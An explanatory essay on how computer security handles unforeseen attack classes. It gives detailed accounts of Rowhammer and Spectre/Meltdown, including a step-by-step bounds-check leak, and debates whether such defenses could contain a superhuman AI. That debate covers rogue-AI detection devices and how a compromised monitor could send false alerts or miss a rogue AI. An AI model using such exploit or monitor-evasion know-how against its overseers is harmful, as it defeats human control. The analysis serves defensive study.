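# How computer security copes with attacks nobody foresaw, and whether its lessons hold against a superhuman inventor

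## Unknown flaws, unknown kinds of flaw, and the defenses meant for both

Computer security aims to keep people from reading, changing or blocking information against its owner's wishes. Much of the work is finding and repairing particular mistakes. Another part, older than the personal computer, deals with mistakes nobody has found yet and ways of attacking nobody has thought of. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, explains why this part is needed. It calls security a negative requirement because the goal is that no unauthorized use ever happens. To prove success, designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. By 1975, test break-ins on a large number of general-purpose systems had all succeeded.

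### Flaws, exploits and threat models

A *vulnerability* is a property of a system that lets someone make it do what its owner meant to rule out. Suppose an online shop lets customers look up an order by typing its number. A program inserts the typed text into a database command that amounts to "show every order whose number is" followed by the text. The programmer meant to accept only digits, but wrote a check that just looks for a digit somewhere in the text. If a visitor types "17 or 1=1", the text passes the check, and the command becomes an instruction to show every order whose number is 17 or for which one equals one. Since one always equals one, the visitor gets every customer's orders, including names and addresses. This trick is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to communicate with databases. Both the sequence of steps and the faulty digit check follow examples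 in the *CWE Glossary*, which accompanies a public catalog of weaknesses maintained by MITRE, an American nonprofit.

The *exploit* is the working method that uses the vulnerability, here nine typed characters. If the maker of the shop's software does not know about the vulnerability, it is a *zero-day*, and no fix exists because nobody who could write one knows it is needed. NIST's *zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the American standards institute, refers only to a "previously unknown" vulnerability. TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* more exactly describes the vulnerability as unknown to those responsible for fixing it, since the intruder may have known about it for years.

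A *vulnerability class* is a family of vulnerabilities that share one underlying mechanism, such as SQL injection or writing past the end of a memory buffer. According to OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a type of vulnerability has a CWE number, while a specific flaw in a specific product receives a CVE number once it is public. Alec Summers, who leads the CWE program at MITRE, says that a single kind of mistake can cause many hundreds of vulnerabilities across products. Someone who understands the class therefore understands how hundreds of flaws work before anyone has found them.

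Designers decide what to defend against using a *threat model*, which lists what an attacker can do and what the defense takes for granted. *Defense in Depth*, an undated US National Security Agency (NSA) paper from late 2000 or after, gives an early one with five classes of attack: listening in on communications, active attacks over the network, attacks from close by, exploitation of insiders, and attacks through the suppliers of the technology. Other threat models start from the attacker's access. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI systems that act through software tools, distinguishes an outsider who can only plant material where the system will read it, a user who can type to it directly, and an insider who can alter its parts.

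The shop's threat model might allow for visitors typing anything into any box, but assume that no visitor can touch the database server and that the memory chips return whatever the program stored in them. Few web shop designers would think to write down the assumption about the memory chips.

### Three degrees of surprise

The mildest surprise is an unknown flaw of a known class. For example, another page of the same shop contains the same mistake. Nobody knows which page, but reviewers can search the code for commands assembled from typed text, and the maker can switch to a way of calling the database that keeps commands and typed text apart. A zero-day can be a flaw of this kind, because the term means only that the maker doesn't know about the flaw, not that its mechanism is new.

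A known kind of flaw is worse when it appears somewhere the designers thought safe. Suppose the shop now correctly checks everything that customers type, but also copies product names every night from a supplier's file. Nobody checks the file because customers can't edit it, but someone who breaks into the supplier can. MITRE's glossary calls this error "modification of assumed-immutable data", meaning that the developer wrongly believed an adversary could not influence certain data. Any textbook would have described the attack, and the designers were wrong only about where it could start.

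Other flaws belong to an *unforeseen class*, which from here on means one that the defenders had not described when they designed the system. Attackers can exploit such a flaw even when every line of the shop's program is correct. Rowhammer changes bits in memory by rapidly reading the rows next to them, and Spectre extracts secrets from work that a processor did on a guess and then discarded. Scott Constable, an engineer at Intel, says one reason hardware designers miss flaws like Spectre is that they often come from a combination of seemingly unrelated optimizations. A team that inspects each optimization alone may find nothing wrong.

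The catalog's history gives a rough idea of the gap. Until version 4.0, in February 2020, the list covered only software, according to MITRE's *News & Events*. Spectre became public in January 2018, but MITRE didn't add the general entry for its family, *CWE-1420*, until February 2024, more than six years later. Researchers and chip makers studied the problem intensively in the meantime, so the delay reflects how long the industry took to agree on a standard description. Still, a chip designer who read the whole catalog in 2017 would have found no hardware entries.

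The borders between these degrees are not sharp. Spectre extracts secrets through small timing differences. This is a *side channel*, a leak through timing, power use or another physical effect instead of through the intended output. Side channels were already known, and Saltzer and Schroeder had listed shielding a computer against interception of its electromagnetic radiation among ordinary security techniques. Someone who defines classes of attack broadly could therefore call Spectre a known class in a new place. How surprising an attack was depends partly on how general a description counts as foreseeing it.

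### Why signatures and patches come late

A *signature* is a recorded pattern of a known attack, which a filter compares with incoming data. A *patch* is a change to a program that removes a particular vulnerability. Both work only after somebody has found the attack or the vulnerability. If the shop's owner blocks the text "1=1", the next visitor can type "2=2" instead. A patch does better because it stops every wording of the attack, but the program's maker must first know about the vulnerability. The same limit applies to hardware. Linux can list the named flaws that affect the processor it runs on. MITRE rates such checks as highly effective for known weaknesses but warns that they may not be useful for unknown ones.

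Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a system should refuse access by default and grant it only by permission, because omissions from a list of permitted actions are easier to notice than omissions from a list of forbidden ones. If a list of permitted actions is missing something, a legitimate user is refused and complains, so the mistake is found quickly. A gap in a list of forbidden actions lets an attacker through, and normal use may never reveal it. A correct digits-only check in the shop works by permission. It stops "2=2" and every other injected command at that box, including wordings no one has invented yet, but it doesn't stop attacks that never pass through the box.

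### Compartments and least privilege

Because no one knew how to build a system without flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended eight design principles that tend to reduce the number and seriousness of flaws. The list grew out of practice. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer had drawn five principles from his experience with Multics, an early system that let many people share one computer, and published them a year before the eight.

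One of the eight principles is *least privilege*: each program and each user should have only the access that the task needs. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" compares it to the military rule of "need-to-know" and values it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. Least privilege also guides *compartmentalization*, the division of a system into parts so that control of one does not give control of the others. In the shop, the program behind the order page gets permission to read orders and nothing else, and card numbers sit in a separate database under a separate program. The visitor can still use the injection to read other people's addresses, but the card numbers and prices stay out of reach. These limits help even if nobody foresaw SQL injection, which makes the method attractive against unforeseen classes of flaw.

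The walls are themselves made of hardware and software. In the simplest version that Saltzer and Schroeder described, the processor stores two numbers that give the start and length of the running program's memory. Hardware checks every memory request against those numbers and blocks any that fall outside the range. Only a supervisor program, which runs with a special bit switched on, can change the numbers. An ordinary program can switch that bit on only by handing control to the supervisor in the same step.

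The protection then depends on the hardware check and the supervisor. If the supervisor errs, it may give a program the wrong boundaries. Such components belong to the *trusted base*, the parts that must work correctly for any of the protections to hold. Compartmentalization works only if this base is sound and nothing passes between compartments except through the doors. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that every mechanism shared by several users is a potential path for information between them, and advised designers to share as little as possible. They also noted that where a frontal attack is logically impossible, an attacker can still wait for an accidental hardware failure, though Rowhammer later let attackers cause hardware failures deliberately.

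### Assume breach

Walls can limit an intruder even when nobody suspects one is present. To *assume breach* is to go further and design and operate a system as if an intruder were already inside. The idea circulated among specialists before officials took it up. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a publication of the US standards institute, traces it to a Defense Department plan called "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, an industry group that in 2004 publicized the case against relying on a guarded perimeter. An attacker who gets past such a perimeter can move from machine to machine unhindered.

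On December 16, 2010, Debora Plunkett, whose NSA directorate protected national security networks, said publicly at a forum that the agency now worked this way: "We have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in," Fox News reported. eWeek remarked that the NSA was taking old advice, and the statement mattered mostly because of who made it. At the same forum Mike McConnell, a former head of the NSA who by then ran the intelligence business of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, said that an outside inspection had found intruders in every major computer system of consequence. James Peery of Sandia National Laboratories made the same case to senators in March 2012 (*Senate Hearing 112-590, Part 5*). He argued that no one expects to keep every spy out of the country, and that network owners should think the same way. An adversary who cannot get in through an internet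 gateway will get in through the supply chain, he said, so the owner has to operate and protect the data with the adversary present.

The present-day form is "zero trust", in which the system checks who is making each request and whether they need what they ask for, wherever on the network the request comes from, and watches for odd behavior. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines* assume that a breach is inevitable or has probably already happened, and aim to contain the damage automatically. In the shop, the order program would have to identify itself to the database with every request, and the system would cut off a visitor who suddenly retrieved fifty thousand orders.

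That cutoff depends on a component that the intruder does not control. Plunkett advised assuming that all components are unsafe, but if no component can be relied on, none can be trusted to check the others. Rose and colleagues accordingly listed subversion of the decision process first among the threats to zero trust. Monitoring also works only if the intruder leaves traces. Plunkett said in the same talk that the most sophisticated adversaries would go unnoticed. Thirty-five years earlier, Saltzer and Schroeder had doubted that a system could reliably record its own compromise, because a clever attacker can undo the record. Finally, the owner must be able to survive whatever happens before the alarm.

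### Defense in depth

*Defense in depth* means using several different defenses so that an attack must get past all of them. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the term in the agency's *Defense in Depth* from First World War trench systems to the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. Engineers there spoke of "lines of defense": trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling, and, as a last resort, a device that would destroy the reactor to save the operators' lives. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have first described safety design at Hanford in 1958, and in 1965 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission applied it to civilian reactors. The NRC (2016) justifies the layers as a way to compensate for lack of knowledge, since even an accident that engineers anticipated may unfold in unexpected ways.

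The NSA's paper on the subject applies the same reasoning to networks. Even the best products have weaknesses, and an adversary will eventually find one. The paper therefore recommends putting several mechanisms between the adversary and the target, each of which presents "unique obstacles" and can detect attacks as well as block them. Its example, one firewall (a filter on network traffic) inside another, fits this requirement poorly, because a single flaw may open both if they run the same maker's software.

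Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, meaning that one event or flaw defeats several defenses at once. The standard example is the tsunami that struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011. Nuclear Engineering International judged that the plant's engineered systems had held up remarkably well, even under loads well beyond those they were designed for. But the wave overwhelmed a rudimentary form of defense in depth, built on rules such as the single-failure criterion, under which a safety system must keep working when any one component fails. Defense in depth assumes that its layers fail independently, because only then do several small chances of failure multiply into a tiny one. Attackers deliberately look for weaknesses that the layers share, which a tsunami hits only by accident.

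### The proposed analogy

Engineers already use these practices to protect AI systems; Kim and colleagues, for instance, organize their survey of defenses around defense in depth. A more ambitious proposal uses computer security as a model for how a whole society might protect itself from a *superhuman inventor*, an AI that can find and use techniques that human experts would not find in the time available. People would presume that some attacks will succeed, divide what they depend on so that no single success is fatal, and combine defenses that have little in common. Supporters can point out that security engineers have met unforeseen classes of flaw before and that the digital world still runs. Critics answer that the model fails against such an inventor, which might find a weakness that all the divisions and defenses share, using methods that the defenders would not recognize even if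 they saw them. The dispute depends on what these practices achieved when an unforeseen class of flaw appeared, and on whether human attackers are a fair guide to such an inventor.

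## Rowhammer: changing memory by reading it

Every security barrier inside a computer depends on memory keeping what was last written to it. Rowhammer, which researchers made public in 2014, breaks that assumption. A program that reads parts of a memory chip fast enough can change bits in other parts, including parts it has no permission to touch. In *RowHammer*, their retrospective on the discovery, Mutlu and Kim call it perhaps the first circuit-level failure to cause a practical and widespread security vulnerability.

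### How the bits flip

A computer's main memory consists of DRAM chips. Each bit is stored in a cell with a capacitor, which holds a small electric charge, and a transistor, which works as a switch. The bit is a 1 or a 0 depending on whether the capacitor is full or empty. The charge leaks, so the computer has to restore it before the value is lost. The standard for DDR3, the generation of memory in which researchers first showed Rowhammer, requires a cell to hold its value for at least 64 milliseconds. The memory controller, which manages the chips, refreshes every row of cells once in that time.

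All the cells in a row share one wire, the wordline. To read anything in the row, the chip raises the voltage on the wordline, which turns on the cells' switches and lets their charge flow into a buffer. This drains the cells, so the buffer immediately writes the charge back. Further reads of the same row come from the buffer. Before the chip can read another row in the same block of memory, it has to close the first row by lowering the voltage. Refreshing a row is electrically the same as opening it.

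Each time the voltage on a wordline goes up and down, some cells in the neighboring rows lose charge a little faster than usual. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, suggested several reasons, including that the changing voltage spills over to the next wordline and briefly half-opens its switches. A single opening does no harm, but a row can open and close in about 50 nanoseconds, so a program can open it more than a million times between two refreshes. In one module the team measured closely, 139,000 openings, which take about seven milliseconds, were enough to cause an error. By then a neighboring cell may have lost so much charge that the next refresh reads the wrong value and restores it at full strength.

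The team checked the explanation with a control experiment. A program that read a single row over and over caused no errors, because the row stayed open and the buffer supplied every read. A program that made the chip keep opening and closing rows, without writing anything to memory while it ran, flipped thousands of bits on each of three Intel processors and a few dozen on an AMD processor.

On special test boards, 110 of 129 memory modules from three manufacturers showed such errors, including all those made in 2012 and 2013. The boards control memory more precisely than ordinary software can, so software might be able to attack fewer of the modules, as Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues point out in *FLIPPYRAM* (2026). Manufacturers had tried to prevent interference between cells since the first commercial DRAM chip, by insulating the cells better and testing chips before sale. Each new generation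 made this harder, because smaller cells hold less charge and sit closer together.

### Why correct software does not help

Kim and colleagues named two rules that Rowhammer violates: reading should never change data, and writing should change only the address being written to. A hammering program passes the boundary check that Saltzer and Schroeder described because it accesses only its own memory. The bits that change are in a row the program never requested, so the check has no request to refuse. Even a machine-checked proof that the boundary check is correct would not help, since such proofs usually assume that the memory chips work as specified.

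The 2014 team thought some engineering effort could turn the effect into an attack, and left that work to others. Seaborn and Dullien (2015), writing on the blog of Google's Project Zero security team, built two attacks. One escaped from Native Client, a Google system for safely running untrusted programs. Native Client inspected a program's instructions before running them and rejected any that might be unsafe. A bit flip after the inspection could turn an approved instruction into a different one, and the attack could use about 13 percent of the possible flips in the code it targeted.

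The other attack took over Linux. An operating system keeps tables that record which parts of physical memory each program may use, and it stores these tables in memory too. Flipping a bit in a suitable entry gave the attacking program access to one of its own tables. By editing that table, the program could reach all the memory in the machine. Both attacks changed data that the protection relied on, so the memory chips were part of the trusted base.

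The flips tend to recur in the same cells, which also helped the attackers. When Kim and colleagues repeated a test ten times on three modules, about three quarters of the weak cells failed every time. An attacker can therefore learn in advance which cells are weak and whether a flip there would be useful.

Layered defenses gave mixed results. Seaborn and Dullien noted that someone might have chained their two attacks, using one hardware flaw to go from the sandbox to full control of the operating system. The sandbox and the operating system both assumed reliable memory, so this is a clear common-cause failure. A version of Native Client for the open web had a further layer, a translator that produced the processor's instructions itself. An attacker would have had to break the translator before issuing the instruction that the hammering relied on. This layer helped because it restricted what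 a program could make the processor do, though its designers were not thinking of memory cells.

Before the attack appeared, chip engineers knew about the effect, and some security researchers knew that memory errors could be dangerous. Intel had filed patent applications about "row hammer" by 2012, and in 2003 Govindavajhala and Appel had shown that random memory errors could let a program escape from a Java sandbox. Seaborn and Dullien suspected that manufacturers had treated Rowhammer only as a reliability problem, and argued that more public discussion would have revealed the danger sooner. The people who designed sandboxes and operating systems still hadn't foreseen this class of attack, because they had assumed in their threat models that reading memory could not change someone else's data.

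### Faster refresh and error correction

The quickest repair was to refresh memory more often, which leaves an attacker less time. Kim and colleagues calculated that one of their modules would need a refresh every 8.2 milliseconds instead of every 64. Memory would then spend 11 to 35 percent of its time refreshing, compared with 1.4 to 4.5 percent at the normal rate. Few buyers would accept that, so a milder increase was more likely. Seaborn and Dullien tested one laptop before and after an update to its BIOS, the built-in software that configures the hardware. Before the update, they needed less than five minutes to flip a bit. Afterwards, they at first thought the problem was gone, but bits flipped again after almost forty minutes of hammering. They guessed that the update had raised the refresh rate.

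They also got Native Client to forbid the instruction that had let their program force each read out to the memory chips. Without it, a processor normally serves repeated reads from the cache, a small, fast store of recent data. They warned that ordinary reads in the right pattern might also bypass the cache, in which case a web page might be able to hammer memory through JavaScript. In 2016 Gruss, Maurice and Mangard published such an attack, showing that the ban had closed only the route that the first attackers found easiest.

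Servers often have error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data. The usual code repairs one wrong bit in a 64-bit word and detects two, but may miss three or more. This works well against accidents, because two random errors rarely land in the same word. Hammering causes many more errors. Kim and colleagues examined three modules closely, and in the worst they found about 9.7 million words with one flipped bit, 181,856 with two and 2,266 with three or more. They concluded that the code was not a safe defense. Cojocar and colleagues confirmed this in 2019 by attacking error-correcting DDR3 memory, and *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did the same for servers with the newer DDR4. Error correction still made attacks harder, because an attacker needed several flips in the same word.

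### Trackers, decoys and counters

A more direct defense is to notice which rows a program is hammering and refresh their neighbors in time. In 2014 a counter for every row seemed to require too much hardware, since a computer has millions of rows. Kim and colleagues instead proposed that each time a row closes, the memory controller refresh one of its two neighbors, chosen at random, with a small probability *p*. A given neighbor is therefore refreshed with probability *p*/2 each time, and the chance that it goes without a refresh through *N* openings is (1 − *p*/2)^*N*. For *p* = 0.001 and *N* = 100,000 openings in a 64-millisecond window, that is about 2 in 10^22. An attacker cannot get around this by changing the pattern of reads, because the refresh probability doesn't depend on the pattern.

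But if a newer chip with smaller cells flips bits after 10,000 openings, the same formula gives a failure chance of about 0.7 percent in a single window, and engineers would have to raise *p* and accept slower memory. The scheme also protects only the rows its designers regard as neighbors. The 2014 team could not rule out effects on rows farther away, and in 2022 Kogler and colleagues flipped bits in such rows.

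With DDR4, memory makers chose *target row refresh* (TRR) instead. The chip tracks which rows open unusually often and refreshes the rows beside them, but it can track only a limited number. The makers kept the details secret. In 2020 Frigo and colleagues presented TRRespass, which overwhelmed the tracker by mixing the hammered rows with decoys. According to Heckel and colleagues, it flipped bits on 13 of 42 modules.

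TRRespass flipped no bits on the other 29, but this did not show that TRR worked on them, because TRRespass hit decoys and real targets equally often. Its successor Blacksmith, by Jattke and colleagues, searched at random through uneven patterns that hit the real targets harder, and flipped bits on all 40 DDR4 modules tested. The two samples differ, so the rise from 31 to 100 percent does not measure progress exactly, but it suggests that many modules had been safe only from one way of hammering, and secrecy made it hard for buyers to find that out.

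These fixes failed for much the same reason. Each one targeted a feature of the attacks designers had seen, such as the instruction used to bypass the cache or the small number of rows involved, and attackers could change that feature. Every Rowhammer attack depends on a row losing charge when its neighbor opens, so a defense that targets this effect has a better chance against patterns nobody has tried yet.

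*Per-row activation counting* (PRAC), which arrived with the DDR5 generation, is such a defense. It keeps an exact count for each row, which the 2014 team had thought too expensive, so attackers can't use decoys to fill a short list. Researchers have flipped bits in some DDR5 modules, including modules with error correction inside the chip. But Heckel and colleagues report no attack on PRAC itself, so these results don't show that counting fails. An exact count of openings still doesn't measure how long a row stays open. In a related effect, RowPress, keeping a row open for a long time flips bits with fewer openings, and designers have to allow for that when they set the limit.

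### Graphics processors

For about a decade, nearly all this work concerned the memory attached to ordinary processors. Graphics processors (GPUs), which also run most AI models, have their own memory. In 2025 the GPUHammer attack flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU, to make machine-learning models less accurate. By 2026 three more attacks had followed, and all three gave the attacking program control beyond its permissions. They flipped few bits, however, so error correction stopped them, and Nvidia recommended turning it on.

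Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that this advice was not enough. They adapted Blacksmith's uneven hammering to GPUs and worked out when the memory did its protective refreshes. With error correction off, they counted between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia models. The rate on the A6000 was about 7,000 times GPUHammer's on the same model. The hardware had not become weaker, so almost all of the increase came from better technique.

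With error correction on, Lin and colleagues still caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, and each such error disables the card until it is reset. They also gained full control of the host computer. In some cases the GPU detected the error, but the attack finished before the GPU stopped the program. The newer kinds of GPU they tested showed no bit flips. They recommend stronger error correction and hardware defenses such as PRAC, though designers have yet to measure the overhead these would add to a GPU.

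### The dispute over what Rowhammer proves

Rowhammer has also come up in arguments about superhuman AI. In the LessWrong post *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) argued that humanity could make itself safer through many institutions acting together instead of one drastic act by a single laboratory. His example was an internet that had become "way more secure" and included devices to disable computers that seemed to be running rogue AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose views the post partly disputed, asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs had made systems "formally unhackable even taking into account hardware vulnerabilities like Rowhammer."

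Yudkowsky was asking how much a defender would have to guarantee. A proof about software guarantees little if the chips can violate its assumptions, and Rowhammer shows that real chips can. He did not claim that an AI would attack through Rowhammer in particular. Readers who take Rowhammer as evidence about superhuman attackers also need to show that flaws of this kind would be available and useful to such an attacker.

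A commenter called anonymousaisafety, who described a career in hardware and software systems, disputed that step and said that dozens of hardware vulnerabilities exist mainly "to pad security researcher's bibliographies". By the commenter's account, a Rowhammer attacker must know the target's exact hardware and software and which bits to change. The target must run the attacker's code without interruption for minutes or even days, must not check and repair its memory quickly, and must not crash when the wrong bit flips. An attack called Nethammer works over the network without running code on the target, but the commenter objected that it gives no control over where the flips occur.

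The commenter also claimed that engineers can build machines that avoid these attacks. Such a machine runs a fixed program from memory that software cannot rewrite, accepts only a few kinds of input and has no browser or other means of running outside code. To make it safer, three computers can do the same work and vote on the result, so an attacker would have to cause the same error in separate machines at the same moment. Voting is a good defence against Rowhammer, because weak cells differ from chip to chip, so the three computers are unlikely to fail in the same place. But a mistake in the program they share could make all three fail together.

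Another participant asked whether a machine that watches for rogue AI could be this simple, since it has to read whatever arrives from outside and its makers would probably want to update it as AI changes. The commenter proposed a compartmentalized design in which many replaceable computers would read the traffic. Each could send only fixed-format alerts, through a small separate device, to a supervisor with no connection to the wider network. The commenter conceded that an intruder in one of the reading computers might still send false alerts or hold back true ones, and that the detector might fail to recognize a rogue AI. The design limits the damage from a break-in, but the computers that read the traffic, which is the difficult part of the job, remain exposed.

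### Testing the dispute on ordinary machines

In 2022 neither side had good figures for ordinary computers, because most experiments used at most a few dozen memory modules in laboratories. To test other people's machines, Heckel and colleagues prepared about 3,000 USB sticks that would start a computer, work out how its memory was arranged and run up to seven hammering tools without help from the user. Between December 30, 2024 and June 30, 2025 they received 1,006 data sets from 822 systems. Bits flipped in 126 of the data sets, or 12.5 percent.

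The rate was 27 percent for the older DDR3 memory and 9 percent for DDR4. None of the 83 data sets from DDR5 machines contained a flip, but the study did not include the only tool that had flipped bits in DDR5 by then. That tool is also the first to work well on AMD processors, where the study found flips in only 1.3 percent of data sets, compared with 15.8 percent on Intel.

These results support the commenter on one point: an automatic attack with no advance information about its target fails on most machines. The study also counted flips without attempting break-ins. Several of its tools used a memory setting that an attacker without special permissions usually cannot get, so a real attack would be harder than the test.

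For other reasons, though, the true share of vulnerable machines is probably higher. In 55 percent of the data sets, the software failed to work out how addresses correspond to rows in the chips, and most of the hammering tools could not run without that information. Longer tests also found flips more often, in 4.7 percent of three-hour runs, 10.6 percent of eight-hour runs and 30.7 percent of sixty-hour runs. The sixty-hour figure may not be typical, because those runs came from the researchers' own computer rooms, where the machines had similar memory. Heckel and colleagues regard 12.5 percent as a low estimate and think better techniques might raise the share to between 20 and 40 percent.

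The study therefore helps to separate the commenter's conditions. Knowing the hardware and finding the right pattern take skill and patience, and a superhuman attacker would presumably have more of both. The history of TRR and the GPU attacks supports this, since human researchers kept finding flips in hardware that had looked safe. Other conditions depend on how the owner builds the machine. An attacker who cannot run code on a small voting system gains little from knowing exactly which of its memory cells are weak. Cloud owners, by contrast, rent out their computers to run strangers' code.

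The commenter anonymousaisafety wrote in 2022 that eight years of research had produced no known attack outside the laboratory. The later studies describe Rowhammer as a practical threat, but the attacks that Heckel and colleagues and Lin and colleagues discuss are all the work of researchers. Someone may have used it unnoticed, as the commenter admitted, but it is more likely that criminals and spies have easier methods, such as persuading someone to open a malicious file. The lack of known attacks is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who cannot use the easier methods, or for whom the hard ones have become easy.

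## Spectre and Meltdown: secrets leaked by a processor's guesses

Unlike Rowhammer, which lets a program change data it has no permission to touch, Spectre and Meltdown let a program read such data. Researchers made these two flaws public in January 2018. Both flaws work against software without mistakes, because they exploit a technique that processors use to save time. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, found the technique vulnerable on Intel and AMD chips and on ARM-based phone chips, which together run billions of devices.

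### Working ahead on a guess

A processor can add two numbers in a single tick of its clock, but it may wait several hundred ticks for a number to arrive from main memory. Often the program's next step depends on that number. A modern processor guesses which way the program will go and carries on without waiting, which engineers call *speculative execution*. A component called the branch predictor makes the guess from a record of what happened at recent forks in the program. The processor saves a copy of its registers, the small stores that hold the values it is working on, and runs the instructions along the guessed path. It keeps the results if the guess was right, which saves time, and otherwise restores the registers and takes the other path. The processor can run far ahead before it discovers a wrong guess. On one tablet computer, the Spectre attack still worked when Kocher and colleagues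 put 188 simple instructions between the undecided fork and the step that leaked the secret.

Discarded work doesn't affect the program's results, so designers had assumed that a wrong guess could not harm security. But when the processor undoes a wrong guess, it restores the registers and not the cache, so any data it fetched while following that guess stays in the cache. A program cannot list the cache's contents, but it can tell whether data was cached by timing its own reads, because data arrives much sooner from the cache than from main memory. The Spectre team's demonstration program counted any read that took 80 ticks or less as coming from the cache. This timing difference makes the cache a side channel, which cryptographers had used for years to steal keys.

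### A bounds check, step by step

Suppose a program holds a list of 16 numbers and lets outsiders ask about them by position. It first checks that the position is smaller than the size of the list. Then it looks up the number and uses it to pick a place in a second table:

```
if (x < size)
    y = table[list[x] * 512]
```

The check is correct. A request for position 1,000 should get nothing, even though the memory 1,000 places past the start of the list may hold something private. In the Spectre team's demonstration, the secret was the sentence "The Magic Words are Squeamish Ossifrage." A computer stores its first letter, T, as the number 84. If the T sits at position 1,000, the attack goes like this:

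1. The attacker asks for valid positions several times, so that the branch predictor comes to expect the check to succeed.
2. The attacker clears the size of the list and the whole second table out of the cache.
3. The attacker asks for position 1,000. The processor has to wait for the size to arrive from main memory, so it guesses that the check will succeed. It reads position 1,000, gets 84, multiplies by 512 and fetches place 43,008 of the table.
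4. The size arrives. Since 1,000 is not less than 16, the processor throws the work away and the program returns nothing.
5. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places where the fetch could have landed: 0, 512, 1,024 and so on. Only place 43,008 is fast, so the secret byte is 84.

Processors fetch memory in blocks of 64 or 128 bytes, so multiplying by 512 spaces the possible places far enough apart that no two share a block. The attacker then moves on to position 1,001. The team's unoptimized code read about 10 kilobytes per second this way.

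Kocher and colleagues listed protections that Spectre undermines, including sandboxes, separate processes, memory-safe languages and programs that come with a proof of their safety. All of them depend on the processor faithfully carrying out a program's safety checks. Speculative execution can bypass those checks, which lets a Spectre attacker read data but not alter it.

A second form of Spectre gives the attacker more control. Some instructions jump to an address stored in memory. While the processor waits for that address, it predicts the destination from a record of earlier jumps and starts running the code there. On the chips that researchers tested, programs shared this record, and the processor identified a jump by only part of its address. An attacker could therefore make jumps in one program that briefly sent another program to a snippet of code the attacker had chosen. Jann Horn,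 of Google's Project Zero, did this from inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind cloud companies rent out. After 10 to 30 minutes of preparation, he could read the host computer's memory at about 1,500 bytes per second.

Spectre needs suitable code in the victim. Horn had not found existing code that he could exploit with the bounds-check attack, so he supplied his own through eBPF, a Linux facility that let ordinary users give the operating system small programs to run. Web browsers also run code supplied by strangers. Kocher and colleagues wrote JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read private memory from the Chrome process running it. Chrome's developers had made its clock less precise to prevent timing attacks, so the team started a second thread that only counted down, and used it as a clock.

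### Meltdown

Meltdown depends on how operating systems used to arrange memory, not on a trained predictor or suitable code in the victim. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can access all of the computer's memory. To make switching between a program and the kernel fast, operating systems kept the kernel's memory among the addresses every program could name, but marked those addresses off limits. A program that tried to read one got an error instead of the data.

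*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) showed that Intel processors can fetch a value before they finish checking whether the program is allowed to read it. These processors run instructions out of order, starting later ones before earlier ones have finished. For a moment before the error, the attacker's next instructions can use the forbidden value to choose a place in a table, as in step 3 above. The processor then cancels these instructions, but the cache keeps a trace, which a program prepared for the error can find by timing its reads.

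On Linux and Apple's OS X, the kernel's addresses covered all of the computer's physical memory, so any program could read any other program's data. Lipp and colleagues read data at 503 kilobytes per second with 0.02 percent of it wrong, and recovered passwords saved in the Firefox browser. The attack could also read data across containers, a light form of separation that cheaper hosting companies used between customers. It worked on Intel designs going back to 2010. The team could not reproduce it on AMD or ARM chips. Those chips also ran instructions past the forbidden read, however, so a faster version might have succeeded.

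In Meltdown, a program uses data before the processor finishes checking its permission to read them, and a chip maker can change this in a new design. *Fallout* (2019), a paper on a related attack, points out that a Spectre attack only makes the victim's code handle data that the victim was allowed to read. Chip makers therefore have no faulty permission check to repair.

### Several discoverers in one year

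Intel's processors have guessed and fetched ahead in this way since the P6 family of the mid-1990s. Horn reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and ARM on June 1, 2017. By the time the flaws became public seven months later, ten other researchers had reported them too. The Spectre and Meltdown papers both describe Horn's work as independent of theirs.

Anders Fogh, a security consultant at the German firm G DATA Advanced Analytics, came close to finding Meltdown himself. In *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018), he tries to explain the timing by comparing processor research to mapping unknown territory. Researchers start from the same published map, so they see the same frontier and tend to take the same paths. Work on cache timing from around 2005 laid the foundation. In 2013 Hund, Willems and Holz noticed that when a program tries to read kernel memory, the processor does much of the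 work before refusing, and that the delay reveals how the kernel has arranged its memory. In 2016 Evtyushkin and colleagues showed that branch prediction also leaks information. By the end of that year, Fogh writes, Meltdown was a single blind spot on the map, "surrounded on all sides".

Paul Kocher, the Spectre paper's first author, thought instead that the simultaneous discovery was a coincidence and that someone could have found the flaws years earlier.

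The record supports Kocher on the second point. He had published the first timing attacks on cryptography in 1996. Cache attacks were public by 2005, and in 2007 Acıiçmez and colleagues used branch prediction to recover secret keys. A sufficiently curious researcher could have combined these findings about ten years before anyone is known to have done so.

Coincidence is a weaker explanation of the timing. If the pieces were in place by 2005, nobody found the flaws for about twelve years. If independent discoveries had come at a steady rate of one every twelve years, the chance of a second one in the seven months before publication would have been only about 5 percent. Something had probably made discovery more likely by 2017, and the accumulation of published work that Fogh describes is a good candidate. The discoverers also had some contact with one another, since Fogh had discussed his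 idea with members of the group at Graz University of Technology that later helped find Meltdown.

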